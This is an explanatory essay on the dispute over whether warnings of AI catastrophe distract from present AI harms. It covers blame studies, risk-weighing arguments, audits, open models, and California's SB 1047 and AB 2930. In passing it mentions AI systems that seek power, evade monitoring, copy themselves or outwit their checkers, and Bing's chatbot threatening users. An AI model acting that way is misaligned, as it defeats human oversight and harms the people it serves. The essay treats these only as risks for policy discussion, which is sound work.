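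The power-seeking story did not include the developer. In a separate study with less autonomous systems, Carro and Lagnado added a developer, a company that had found the danger in its own tests and released the product anyway to beat its competitors. Participants rated the company's blame at about 78. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but barely affected the AI's, so people seemed able to blame a machine and its maker together. It is still unknown whether they would do so for a machine that seeks power.

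Only one of these experiments tested warnings of catastrophe. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 815 Americans read several pages of articles about AI. Most read explanations of chatbots or recommendation software, written in either humanlike or plain language. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms, and answered questions on four other subjects, including jobs and human control. Humanlike language had little or no immediate effect on their views.

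Another 97 of the participants read articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. The articles substantially changed their views of AI and led them to describe a chatbot in more humanlike terms. This supports the first step of the critics' claim, that warnings encourage people to talk about AI as an agent. But people whose views of AI change don't necessarily blame companies less. That second step is doubtful, at least after a single reading, because humanlike language had only a weak effect in the rest of the experiment.

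### AlgorithmWatch's position paper

AlgorithmWatch's argument about responsibility is different because it does not depend on how people react to particular words. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (September 2025), Loi, Müller and Spielkamp accept long-term risks as a proper subject but object to making artificial general intelligence the sole focus. They put less weight on intent than Spielkamp did in 2023, though they say such risks are convenient for companies because they don't threaten current profits.

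AlgorithmWatch's warning against treating superintelligence as inevitable also matters for who is held responsible. If everyone believes it is coming anyway, its builders can present their decision to build it as a response to events.

Loi and colleagues also object to multiplying a small chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, because the result will outweigh any present harm. This is a fair criticism of some longtermists, but people can fear extinction without counting future generations. A 1 percent chance of killing the eight billion people now alive is an expected loss of 80 million lives. Loi and colleagues have a better objection to the 1 percent itself, because that number would come from experts' personal judgments about something that has never happened.

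AlgorithmWatch wants accountability for systems that already exist. Its work includes tools for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights, and investigations of algorithmic discrimination and the working conditions of people who train AI. An assessor using such a tool in 2013 could have asked the Dutch Tax Administration why its model included citizenship.

### Duties on named companies

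People who warn of catastrophe can answer that many of their proposals specify who must act. The pause letter called for audits and liability, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a California bill on catastrophic risks. Fear of a runaway machine was the reason for the bill, but it would have placed duties on companies. Developers of the largest models would have had to hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

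A company isn't excused either when its system acts against its wishes. A car manufacturer can be liable for failed brakes even though it didn't want them to fail. Nguyen and colleagues describe two ways the law could apply the same principle to AI. If courts treated an AI system like an employee, the company would take on the system's whole share of the fault. If they treated it like a product under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove that the company was careless. The European Union will apply strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, but no American state has adopted such a rule for AI.

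Companies may still try to blame the machine. Petersen and Almor mention Air Canada, whose website chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares. The airline told a tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this in 2024 and made the airline pay. Where a victim has to prove carelessness, a company can also argue that nobody could have foreseen what its system would do. Warnings of catastrophe make that defence harder. An executive who signed the extinction statement can't easily claim to have thought AI harmless, although a general warning doesn't prove that anyone could foresee a particular accident.

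The reply works less well for documented harms, because many of these safety proposals cover only the few companies that build the most capable models. They would not have applied to the Dutch Tax Administration, and they don't apply to most of the hospitals and police forces that use biased software. A 2026 Colorado law, which Nguyen and colleagues also describe, comes closer to what the critics want. When software plays a material part in an important decision and someone sues for discrimination, the law divides fault between the software's developer and the organisation that used it, and assigns none to the software itself.

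## The reply that both kinds of risk can be addressed, and the critics' answers

Many people have answered the distraction argument by saying that society can address both kinds of risk. A legislature, for example, can pass one law on biased hiring software and another on the most capable AI models. The reply is usually only a sentence or two long and can mean several things. Some people mean only that nobody has to choose between the two. Others claim that the same measures reduce both kinds of risk, that present harms can grow into a catastrophe, or that people who disagree about the dangers can still support the same laws.

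### Promising to do both

When the extinction statement came out, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said it would be reckless to prioritise only present harms but also reckless to ignore them, Popular Science reported. In its press release, the Center called it crucial to address the harm AI was already doing around the world.

AI ethics researchers soon said something similar. In June 2023 more than 150 people signed a statement from FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. According to VentureBeat, they included Timnit Gebru, Alondra Nelson and researchers from Google DeepMind. The signatories wrote mainly about present harms and asked policymakers to use the tools their field had already developed. When Nelson shared the statement, she cited a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study, where she was a professor.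 Its members, who came from different sectors and disciplines, agreed that it was "necessary and possible" to address the whole range of concerns. They thought present harms and uncertain future ones both deserved urgent attention.

Critics answer that it is easy to promise to address both kinds of risk. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) cite the computer scientist Mark Riedl's objection that research funding and attention are limited. In Britain, for example, ministers left bias to existing regulators, but the one responsible for discrimination could not afford a single data scientist. Hoes and Gilardi found that people can worry about both dangers at once, but this does little to answer the objection about limited resources, because their participants did not have to divide a budget.

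### Price's principle

The philosopher Huw Price, who co-wrote a reply to *Nature*'s editorial in 2023, later made a general argument for taking unlikely disasters seriously. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Price puts this in words, but simple arithmetic shows how it works. Suppose that a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of size L, which otherwise has probability p. On average, the precaution is worth its cost when

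p × L > C, or p > C / L

If the possible loss is a thousand times greater, a probability a thousand times lower is enough to justify the same precaution.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. They argued for hours against launching, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA's engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests that commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, gives a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that might kill everyone.

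Price concludes that the two sides carry different burdens of proof. Criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a serious error. Wrongly dismissing a threat to humanity would be even worse, so anyone who wants to set the threat aside has to show that it is extremely unlikely. Price objects that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger, but does not claim to know how large it is.

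An obvious objection to Price's principle is that, if tiny probabilities count, it would forbid almost anything for which someone could describe a bad enough result. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of getting it seems to justify handing the wallet over. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable, but replies that in practice people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that the objection is not relevant to AI because the probabilities that experts give for disaster are "very far from tiny".

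The second answer deals with the objection but makes the principle less important, because nobody needs a specially low bar to take a 10 percent chance of extinction seriously. The dispute is then over whether experts' figures mean anything, which Loi and colleagues doubted because the figures come from personal judgment about something that has never happened. Relying on experts, as Price does, doesn't settle that question, since Price says there are major figures on both sides. A false alarm can also do harm. If fear of runaway AI led a government to restrict the technology to three licensed companies, and the danger turned out to be imaginary, the public would have accepted that concentration of power for nothing.

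The principle also leaves open how much effort each danger should get. Suppose a government has £100 million and both kinds of risk qualify for some of it. There may be only enough trained people to spend £15 million well on preventing loss of control, in which case the other £85 million should go to documented harms, even if extinction is much the larger expected loss. If a safety laboratory could make good use of £80 million while regulators had nobody to hire, the division would be nearly the reverse. The right division depends on how much harm the next pound would prevent, which can't be inferred from the size of the danger. Price acknowledges that time and money are finite and recommends a joined-up approach, but doesn't say how to divide them. A critic could therefore accept the whole argument and still think that too much effort goes into preventing extinction.

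Sætra and Danaher suggest dividing effort as companies do, with a risk matrix, a grid that sorts dangers by likelihood and impact. In their tentative version, runaway AI is unlikely but would have a very high impact, while bias is extremely likely but has a lower overall impact. Managers can tolerate each danger, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. They should put effort into addressing each danger in proportion to its size and make sure the responses fit together. A chemicals company, for example, can prevent spills this year while planning for a time when its carbon-intensive business is no longer viable.

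But a company's board controls a single budget, and nobody has that authority over work on AI. The Ford Foundation and Open Philanthropy, for example, cannot redirect each other's money. Someone also has to place the dangers on the grid, and the two sides disagree about where they belong. Sætra and Danaher concede that existential risks are very hard to evaluate and that some people regard the choice of which risks to measure as political in itself.

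### Audits, liability and incident reports

How resources are divided between present and future risks matters less if the same work reduces both. Brauner and Chan (2023), who had volunteered to help draft the extinction statement and collect signatures, argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that it often does, because present and future harms have common causes. Developers do not know how to make AI reliably behave as they intend, and competition pushes companies to release systems before checking them properly. Brauner and Chan's examples include the hospital software that underrated Black patients' needs and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users after a rushed release.

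The hospital case resembles what AI safety researchers fear. The designers wanted to measure need but had the software predict costs, and a more powerful system might also pursue a target that differs from what its makers want. The remedies are less alike, because the manufacturer could reduce the bias by changing what the software predicted, while nobody has a comparably simple fix for a system that can outwit the people who check it.

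Independent audits are probably the best candidate for a measure that serves both purposes. Brauner and Chan point out that auditors had already exposed bias in face recognition, and think they might also catch a system that evades human control or copies itself. The two jobs would look quite different:

| | Audit of hiring software | Audit of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| What auditors need | Applicants' records and the scores they received | Access to the model before release, and a secure place to run it |
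| What they test | Whether equally qualified people from different groups get different scores | Whether the model can evade monitoring, copy itself or help someone make a weapon |
| Who can do it | Statisticians and experts in employment law | Machine-learning engineers and weapons specialists |

The two kinds of audit share mostly legal requirements. Auditors need a right to inspect the system, independence from its maker and protection from lawsuits, and someone must be able to act on what they find. One law could provide all this, but the audit office would still have to divide its staff between them. If it employed only machine-learning engineers, it might never examine a hiring tool.

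Organisations that warn of catastrophe have asked for such measures. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking In The Pause* recommends mandatory third-party audits of certain AI systems and liability for the harm they cause. The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* endorses two proposals by the AI Now Institute, whose leaders were among the sharpest critics of the 2023 letters. One would stop developers of general-purpose AI from using a standard disclaimer to pass all responsibility to the businesses that use their models. The other would regulate these models throughout their development, including the choice of training data.

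The Center's reasons for supporting the second proposal only partly match AI Now's. Rules on training data could reduce bias and protect copyright, but the Center also hopes they would slow "the dangerous pace of AI capabilities research". If companies found a quick and cheap way to comply, that would satisfy someone worried about bias but not someone who wanted the delay.

A duty to report incidents serves both purposes only if the law covers both kinds of incident. A California law that Newsom signed in September 2025 requires developers of the most capable models to report events such as a loss of control that injures someone. It does not require police to report arresting the wrong man after a false face-recognition match.

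Lawfare published a broader version of this reply, which called the two kinds of risk "mostly complementary" because both require oversight at every stage, from design to the adjustments companies make after release. On this view, many rules against present harms are also first steps towards regulating advanced systems, as the groups that wrote to Sunak had argued. This argument is more convincing for legal powers than for technical tests.

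### Present harms as a route to catastrophe

Some researchers argue that the two kinds of risk are connected as well as similar. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that people concerned with the long term should pay attention to present policies because these could significantly affect later outcomes. They reasoned, in a passage Price quotes, that technology can show "strong path dependence", meaning that decisions made now may limit later choices. For example, if a country lets police build a national face-recognition network without limits, a later government inherits the network and the habits that go with it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought that people working on immediate problems could learn from the forecasting done by those concerned with the long term.

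Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, links the two kinds of risk much more closely. Hinton had said in a 2023 interview that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Kasirzadeh argues that this division overlooks one way civilisation could collapse. In the usual "decisive" scenario, a superintelligent machine causes a sudden catastrophe, whereas in the "accumulative" one, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

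Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story, set around 2040, in which no single AI system could have destroyed civilisation. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance has discouraged people from speaking freely, and years of fake media have taught them to distrust what they see. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets collapse, riots break out, and governments struggle to coordinate a response because each is dealing with a crisis and failing infrastructure at home. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

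An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how a crisis can spread, but not why the damage would be permanent, and most economies recovered. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less plausible than the decisive one. She does not estimate the probability of either, and calls for simulations to develop the idea.

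Even if the argument is right, it supports helping only some victims. Mass surveillance and disinformation could plausibly weaken a whole society, but a risk score that keeps Black patients out of a care programme might harm thousands of people for decades without bringing civilisation any closer to collapse. AI ethics researchers can reasonably object to a reply in which such harms matter mainly as steps towards something worse.

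### Where the remedies conflict

The two routes to catastrophe require different kinds of government action. According to Kasirzadeh, the decisive route requires central control, with international monitoring and strict development rules similar to those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The accumulative route requires many separate bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings. Kasirzadeh would combine the two approaches, with central oversight of advanced AI and distributed monitoring of everything else.

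This combination works until both parts apply to the same decision, such as whether a company may publish an open model. An open model is one whose weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are released so that anyone can download, run and change it. People who fear catastrophe worry mainly that nobody can recall the weights afterwards. If a later test finds that the model can help make a biological weapon, copies will already be on thousands of computers, and users can remove the safeguards.

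People who worry about the power of a few companies have strong reasons to want model weights published. Bender and Hanna complained in 2023 that secrecy made the companies' research impossible to check, but outside researchers can study an open model without its maker's permission. Hospitals and small firms can adapt an open model instead of renting one from OpenAI or Google. A ban on publishing weights would protect the largest companies from some competition, the outcome critics of Altman's licences feared.

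A capability threshold could reduce the conflict. Governments could leave most models open, restrict only those that fail a test for dangerous abilities, and give approved researchers access to the restricted ones. But someone would have to set the threshold, and companies with closed models would want it low. Nor do people in the same camp always agree about open release. People have used open image generators to make sexual pictures of real women without their consent, and a campaigner against such pictures may want tighter limits on release than a safety researcher who needs open models for experiments.

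### Agreeing on laws without agreeing on reasons

Two years before the open letters, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed a way to cooperate despite such disagreements in *Bridging the Gap*. They borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement from constitutional law, where people support the same measure for different reasons and leave the deeper argument unresolved. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one example. Stix and Maas think such agreements make sense when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent.

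Their candidates included limits on military AI, action against disinformation, and norms for publishing research that others could misuse. A researcher worried about criminals and one worried about the eventual release of dangerous advanced systems could both support more caution in publishing. Stix and Maas warned that if the two sides quarrelled in public, policymakers might treat them as competing interest groups instead of as a source of expertise. They cited a bitter dispute among nanotechnology researchers in the early 2000s that left the public with a crude and lasting picture of the field.

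Stix and Maas also describe three weaknesses in such agreements. An agreement can break down without warning when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It can end a discussion that might have led both sides to a better policy. And it may cover only a vague principle, such as "responsible AI", that commits nobody to anything. They recommend tying every agreement to a specific measure.

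*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023), as updated by September 2024, lists several joint efforts by people with different views of AI risk. They had signed open letters asking the European Union to include general-purpose AI in its AI Act, calling for restrictions on non-consensual deepfakes, and seeking legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems. The final AI Act did cover general-purpose models, though many others had lobbied over it too.

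The largest joint success came in the United States in 2025. That May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban threatened state laws on deepfakes and biased hiring, and future laws on catastrophic risk. Civil rights groups, unions and child-safety campaigners opposed it, as did organisations that warn of extinction, including the Future of Life Institute. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

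This was the sort of agreement Stix and Maas had in mind, because the groups could oppose the ban without agreeing on which state laws were good. The groups' contribution is hard to measure because state attorneys general and Republican governors also fought the ban, and the vote became so one-sided only after a compromise between two Republican senators collapsed. The victory was also defensive and did not last long. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

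Encode, a youth-led organisation, began in 2020 by campaigning against a California plan to replace cash bail with risk-scoring software. In 2025, it and a group that campaigns for economic security co-sponsored the state law that requires reports of loss of control. The law, which came into force in January 2026, also protects employees who report dangers. Two weeks after signing it, Governor Newsom vetoed a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers.

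In 2024 Newsom had done nearly the opposite, signing bills on deepfakes and vetoing one on catastrophic risk. Together, the two years offer little evidence that one kind of law regularly displaces the other. Newsom objected to the workers' bill because he considered its notice requirements too broad, and nothing suggests that he would have signed it if the catastrophic-risk law had failed. But critics can fairly point out that the alliance won the part of the agenda that covers a few large developers, while workers who face dismissal by algorithm did not get their law.

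Arvind Narayanan, who had criticised the pause letter in 2023, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He thought the two coalitions had often benefited from each other, starting with Biden's executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. Cooperation can also have drawbacks. One commentator who worries about extinction complained in 2025 that AI ethics had discredited the word "safety" in the Trump administration and made it harder to get officials to listen to warnings about extinction.

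### Money, access and the terms of cooperation

Critics who accept that joint action is possible may still refuse it, because the partners would not be equal. Bristow and colleagues report a common view among AI ethics researchers that the people who work on extinction risk are better organised, recruit more students and have placed more sympathisers in influential jobs. Some people on the other side dispute that resources are unequal. If they are, the better-funded partner will tend to decide which joint projects go ahead, even when everyone acts in good faith.

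Other objections concern trust. Bender has said that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms, because they arrived late and ignored years of work by AI's critics. Sætra and Danaher, who quote this, accept that someone with such a view is unlikely to fill in a risk matrix, though they think a truce on a few laws might be possible. Bristow and colleagues mention one concession that could help. Some AI ethics researchers want the other side to acknowledge that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real.

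How a joint programme defines "safety" can also favour one partner. In 2023 Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in the journal *Science* against a narrow technical approach. Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they wanted research that looks at AI together with the people and institutions around it. In the arrest of Robert Williams, for example, a joint programme that studied only the face-recognition software would have missed the poor line-up and the misleading warrant application.

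The word "safety" can also draw a coalition into other people's causes. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* argues that stories about existential risk add to fears that China will win an AI race. Restrictions on advanced chips then become a "safety" issue too, it says, although tension with China may raise existential risk as much as reduce it. A civil rights group that joined an AI safety coalition because of biased policing could find its partners campaigning for export controls.

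Researchers have tried to set more balanced terms for working together. In November 2023 a workshop at Stanford brought together AI safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one participant, Rishi Bommasani, suggested that the public would need to see much more of how companies develop AI before it could tell where to intervene. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that different priorities had led to conflict and looks for research that both groups would value. One co-author is a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, yet the paper takes up Lazar and Nelson's approach and treats AI as part of a larger social system. A joint agenda therefore doesn't have to follow the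 safety side's terms, although agreeing on research topics is easier than sharing a budget.

### Whether agreement on the odds would end the quarrel

Grunewald, who had looked for signs of distraction in Google searches, came to think that the debate about distraction was the wrong one to have. On this view, people disagree about what to prioritise because they disagree about how large the risks are. If they all knew that the chance of everyone dying within a few decades was above 10 percent, they would make it a key priority, and if they knew it was minuscule, they would ignore it.

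Bristow and colleagues partly agree. They describe disagreement over the likelihood of out-of-control AI as one of the root differences between the two camps, which contributes to disputes about money, urgency and good faith. But they think the camps also have different values "independently of the probability they assign" to catastrophe. In their account, people who focus on extinction mostly want to protect the greatest number, including future generations, while AI ethics researchers give priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens.

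This difference hardly matters at Grunewald's extremes, because the worst-off would die along with everyone else, but it matters more in between. If both sides agreed on a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction this century, the expected loss would be 800,000 lives, given the eight billion people alive. Someone who adds up expected losses might put this ahead of most documented harms, while someone who gives priority to people already suffering injustice could accept the same figure and still fund the lawyers of wrongly arrested men first.

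Agreement on the odds would do even less to settle the dispute over seats and power. If everyone accepted a 10 percent chance of extinction, some would conclude that governments should stop companies from building such systems, and others that the most careful company should build them first. Buterin and Alexander both take the danger seriously but disagree sharply about whether worried employees should stay at the companies. The choice between these plans would decide who controls the technology, so it would matter more who gets to make that choice.

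The Senate could drop its session on doomsday scenarios if everyone agreed that the chance of extinction from AI was one in a billion. But union guests were just as scarce at the session on hiring, lending and face recognition. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), published on the day of the extinction statement, says that the greatest risks of technology have historically come from the people who control it. Someone who holds that view has a reason to fight over who is invited to these sessions, whatever the odds of extinction.

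## How industry and accelerationists use the call to focus on real harms

In *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his readers about a week after the extinction statement, the computer scientist Andrew Ng listed other people who doubted it (Ng, 2023). They included Emily Bender, who had called talk of doom a distraction from discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had just published an essay on AI's benefits. Bender wants governments to restrain AI companies far more than they do now, while Andreessen wants governments to let the companies build as fast as they can.

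People who disagree about regulation can all say that real harms matter more than extinction, because the claim ranks two concerns without saying how much anyone should do about either. Ethics researchers who make the claim also ask for stronger rules on systems already in use. Others use it to oppose rules on frontier systems, and accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster with little regulation, tend to oppose both kinds of rules. It helps to check whether a person who says present harms matter more has backed a specific rule against one. This test is imperfect, since someone can care about a harm and still oppose a badly written law. But someone who finds fault with every such law does little to help the people harmed.

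### Six voices from 2023

As the Bletchley summit opened on 1 November 2023, Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, said it was important to stop "proximate challenges" being "crowded out" by speculative predictions. The challenge he had in mind was AI-generated material in the coming elections, and he wanted companies and governments to cooperate on it, according to *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns* (Forrest, 2023). He thought governments should regulate the uses of AI instead of the technology. *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (Hogg, 2023) reported that he also compared fears about AI to old moral panics about radio and the bicycle. Meta had released its language model Llama 2 for anyone to download that July, so limits on open release would have hurt Meta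 more than competitors with closed models.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in October that regulating AI research was "incredibly counterproductive". He accused people who wanted such rules of seeking "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a start-up that sells language models to businesses and is backed by Oracle and Nvidia. In June he said that fears of extinction were distracting people from "real risks with this technology", Mollman (2023) reported. Cohere signed a voluntary Canadian code of conduct on generative AI that September.

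People can reject the extinction warnings and still support regulation, as an open letter from BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, shows. More than 1,370 people signed the letter in July, which said that AI was not an existential threat. The signatories also called for strong regulation and a code of conduct, and the head of BCS wanted licensed professionals to build and manage AI, according to Taylor (2023), in *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’*. BCS would probably gain from licensing, because it awards professional qualifications.

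In June, Ng argued that spending time on far-fetched dangers leaves regulators less time for privacy, transparency and antitrust rules, which would be less convenient for technology companies. This is nearly the same crowding-out claim that Sarah Myers West and Deborah Raji made. By the autumn, Hogg reported, Ng had come to think that no regulation would be better than what governments were proposing. Ng runs businesses that teach AI and invest in AI start-ups.

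Unlike the others, Andreessen didn't ask anyone to attend to present harms instead. In his June essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", he dismissed worries about misinformation, lost jobs and inequality as well as extinction, and argued that existing law already covered the bad uses people had raised. In a manifesto that October, he listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he blamed for demoralising society. Lovely (2024) pointed out in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had invested in OpenAI and that he sat on the board of Facebook's parent company.

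### The case against slowing down

These speakers have serious arguments, and the first is that people die because of delay. If AI would help researchers find a treatment that saves 100,000 people a year, and a new rule delays it by six months, 50,000 people die who would have lived. Nobody can identify them, so legislators may give their deaths too little weight. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026) compares this with nuclear power. Ng thinks exaggerated fears stopped the construction of nuclear plants, and that millions of people died early from the pollution of other fuels as a result.

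The argument is sound but limited, and it gives no reason to focus on one kind of harm over another. A rule that makes a hospital check its software for racial bias can delay a useful product just as a test for dangerous abilities can. And if the chance of catastrophe is as high as many researchers think, the lives lost to delay must be weighed against a much larger expected loss.

The second argument is that the law should regulate finished products rather than the AI models inside them. In *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad*, Ng compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for bombs, they would stop making useful motors. This argument works well for biased hiring, where the harm depends on what an employer does with the software. It works less well for a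 model that can teach someone to make a pathogen, because the model already has that dangerous ability when its developer releases it.

The third argument, about open models, is probably the strongest. Small companies and universities depend on the models that bigger companies publish, and a developer who might be held responsible for anything a stranger does with a downloaded copy has good reason to stop publishing them.

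### California's SB 1047

All three arguments came up in the 2024 fight over Senate Bill 1047, which the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced that February. It applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million, and to expensive modifications of them. In the final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the harms it aimed to prevent were:

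- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms to public safety of similar gravity.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan with tests for these dangers. The developer couldn't have released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling them. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers, and it included plans for a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Its sponsors told Lovely that they were thinking of catastrophes well short of extinction.

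The state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May, but opposition then grew quickly. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic had first asked for large changes, including fewer powers for the state to act before any harm occurred. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter circulated by the start-up investor Y Combinator, warning that vague wording could "kill California tech", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged the governor to sign the bill in a letter that Hinton endorsed, according to VentureBeat.

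Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, made the clearest use of the distraction argument. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she called the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and said it largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes made without consent, environmental damage and lost jobs. She also argued that nobody yet had reliable tests for the dangers the bill described. Two days later the state's chamber of commerce, which also opposed the bill, repeated her list of neglected harms (CalChamber, 2024).

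The complaint about neglect was weak, because California lawmakers had proposed dozens of other AI bills that year, according to The Markup. Lofgren's district covers much of Silicon Valley, and Lovely reported that she had received hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital. But she passes the test, because she and another Californian member of Congress had repeatedly introduced a federal privacy bill that would have given people a right to human review of important automated decisions. The technology industry would have had good reason to dislike the bill.

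In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), eight business and free-market groups called the harms the bill addressed "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used an AI model to cause mass casualties. They wanted the law to punish people who misuse AI instead. The lack of past disasters is some evidence that current models are safe, but the same evidence would exist just before the first disaster. Punishing those responsible for an engineered pandemic would also come too late for its victims.

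The critics were partly right about open models. Lofgren had warned that a compulsory "kill switch" would ruin businesses built on other companies' models. The final text limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled, which excluded models on other people's computers. But it still required developers to take reasonable care that modified copies wouldn't enable a catastrophe, so Meta would have taken a legal risk with each very large model it released openly.

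Lovely, who was sympathetic to the bill, made the distraction charge against its opponents. He argued that they were the ones who kept bringing up existential risk, because arguing about robot takeovers drew attention away from testing and whistleblower rules that polled well. Lofgren's letter partly fits this description, since the bill's text describes the fears behind it better than the word "existential" does.

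### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, for reasons closer to Ng's than to Andreessen's. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power rather than the risk they posed. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give people a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

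The point about small models is a good one, but it supports either covering more models or rejecting the bill. The point about settings applies to a hiring tool, which is dangerous because of where an employer uses it. It is weaker against this bill, since a model that can design a pathogen is dangerous wherever it runs.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules with a better basis in evidence. He also wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days.

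In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng celebrated Newsom's veto of SB 1047, thanked LeCun and Andreessen among others, and asked for more research on AI risks and more transparency about models. Senator Wiener complained that the companies now faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers. Newsom convened a group of experts, whose work led to the narrower law on catastrophic risks that he signed a year later.

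### What happened to the bill on discrimination

The same legislature was considering Assembly Bill 2930, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which addressed one of the harms Lofgren had listed. It covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or a public benefit. According to California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), developers and users of such tools would have had to assess them for discrimination and fix any reasonable risk before using them. People would have had the right to know when software was being used to judge them and, in some cases, to ask for another method. Public prosecutors could have sought $25,000 for each violation that involved discrimination.

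This bill gave the opponents of SB 1047 a chance to support action on present harms, but Google opposed it too. Google argued that discrimination is illegal with or without AI, and that legislators should clarify existing civil rights law instead of creating a separate standard for software. Some of its objections led to amendments. In CCIA's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition of business groups agreed that companies must reduce bias but warned that too much regulation could stop AI from reducing it. CalChamber's *Automated Decision-Making Tools* says that business shares the goal of such bills but "has been unable to support" them because their requirements are impractical. The chamber had nonetheless used the neglect of discrimination as an argument against SB 1047.

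Opposing AB 2930 doesn't prove indifference to discrimination, because ACLU California Action and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also opposed it. But Google and the chamber can't easily argue that talk of catastrophe was keeping California from dealing with bias. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's list of opponents consisted mostly of banks, insurers, hospitals and other organisations that would have had to comply. The Senate shelved the bill on 31 August 2024, according to CalMatters' *AB 2930* (2024), two days after SB 1047 passed. The two bills may have competed for time at the end of the session, but organised opposition is enough to explain why the Senate shelved AB 2930.

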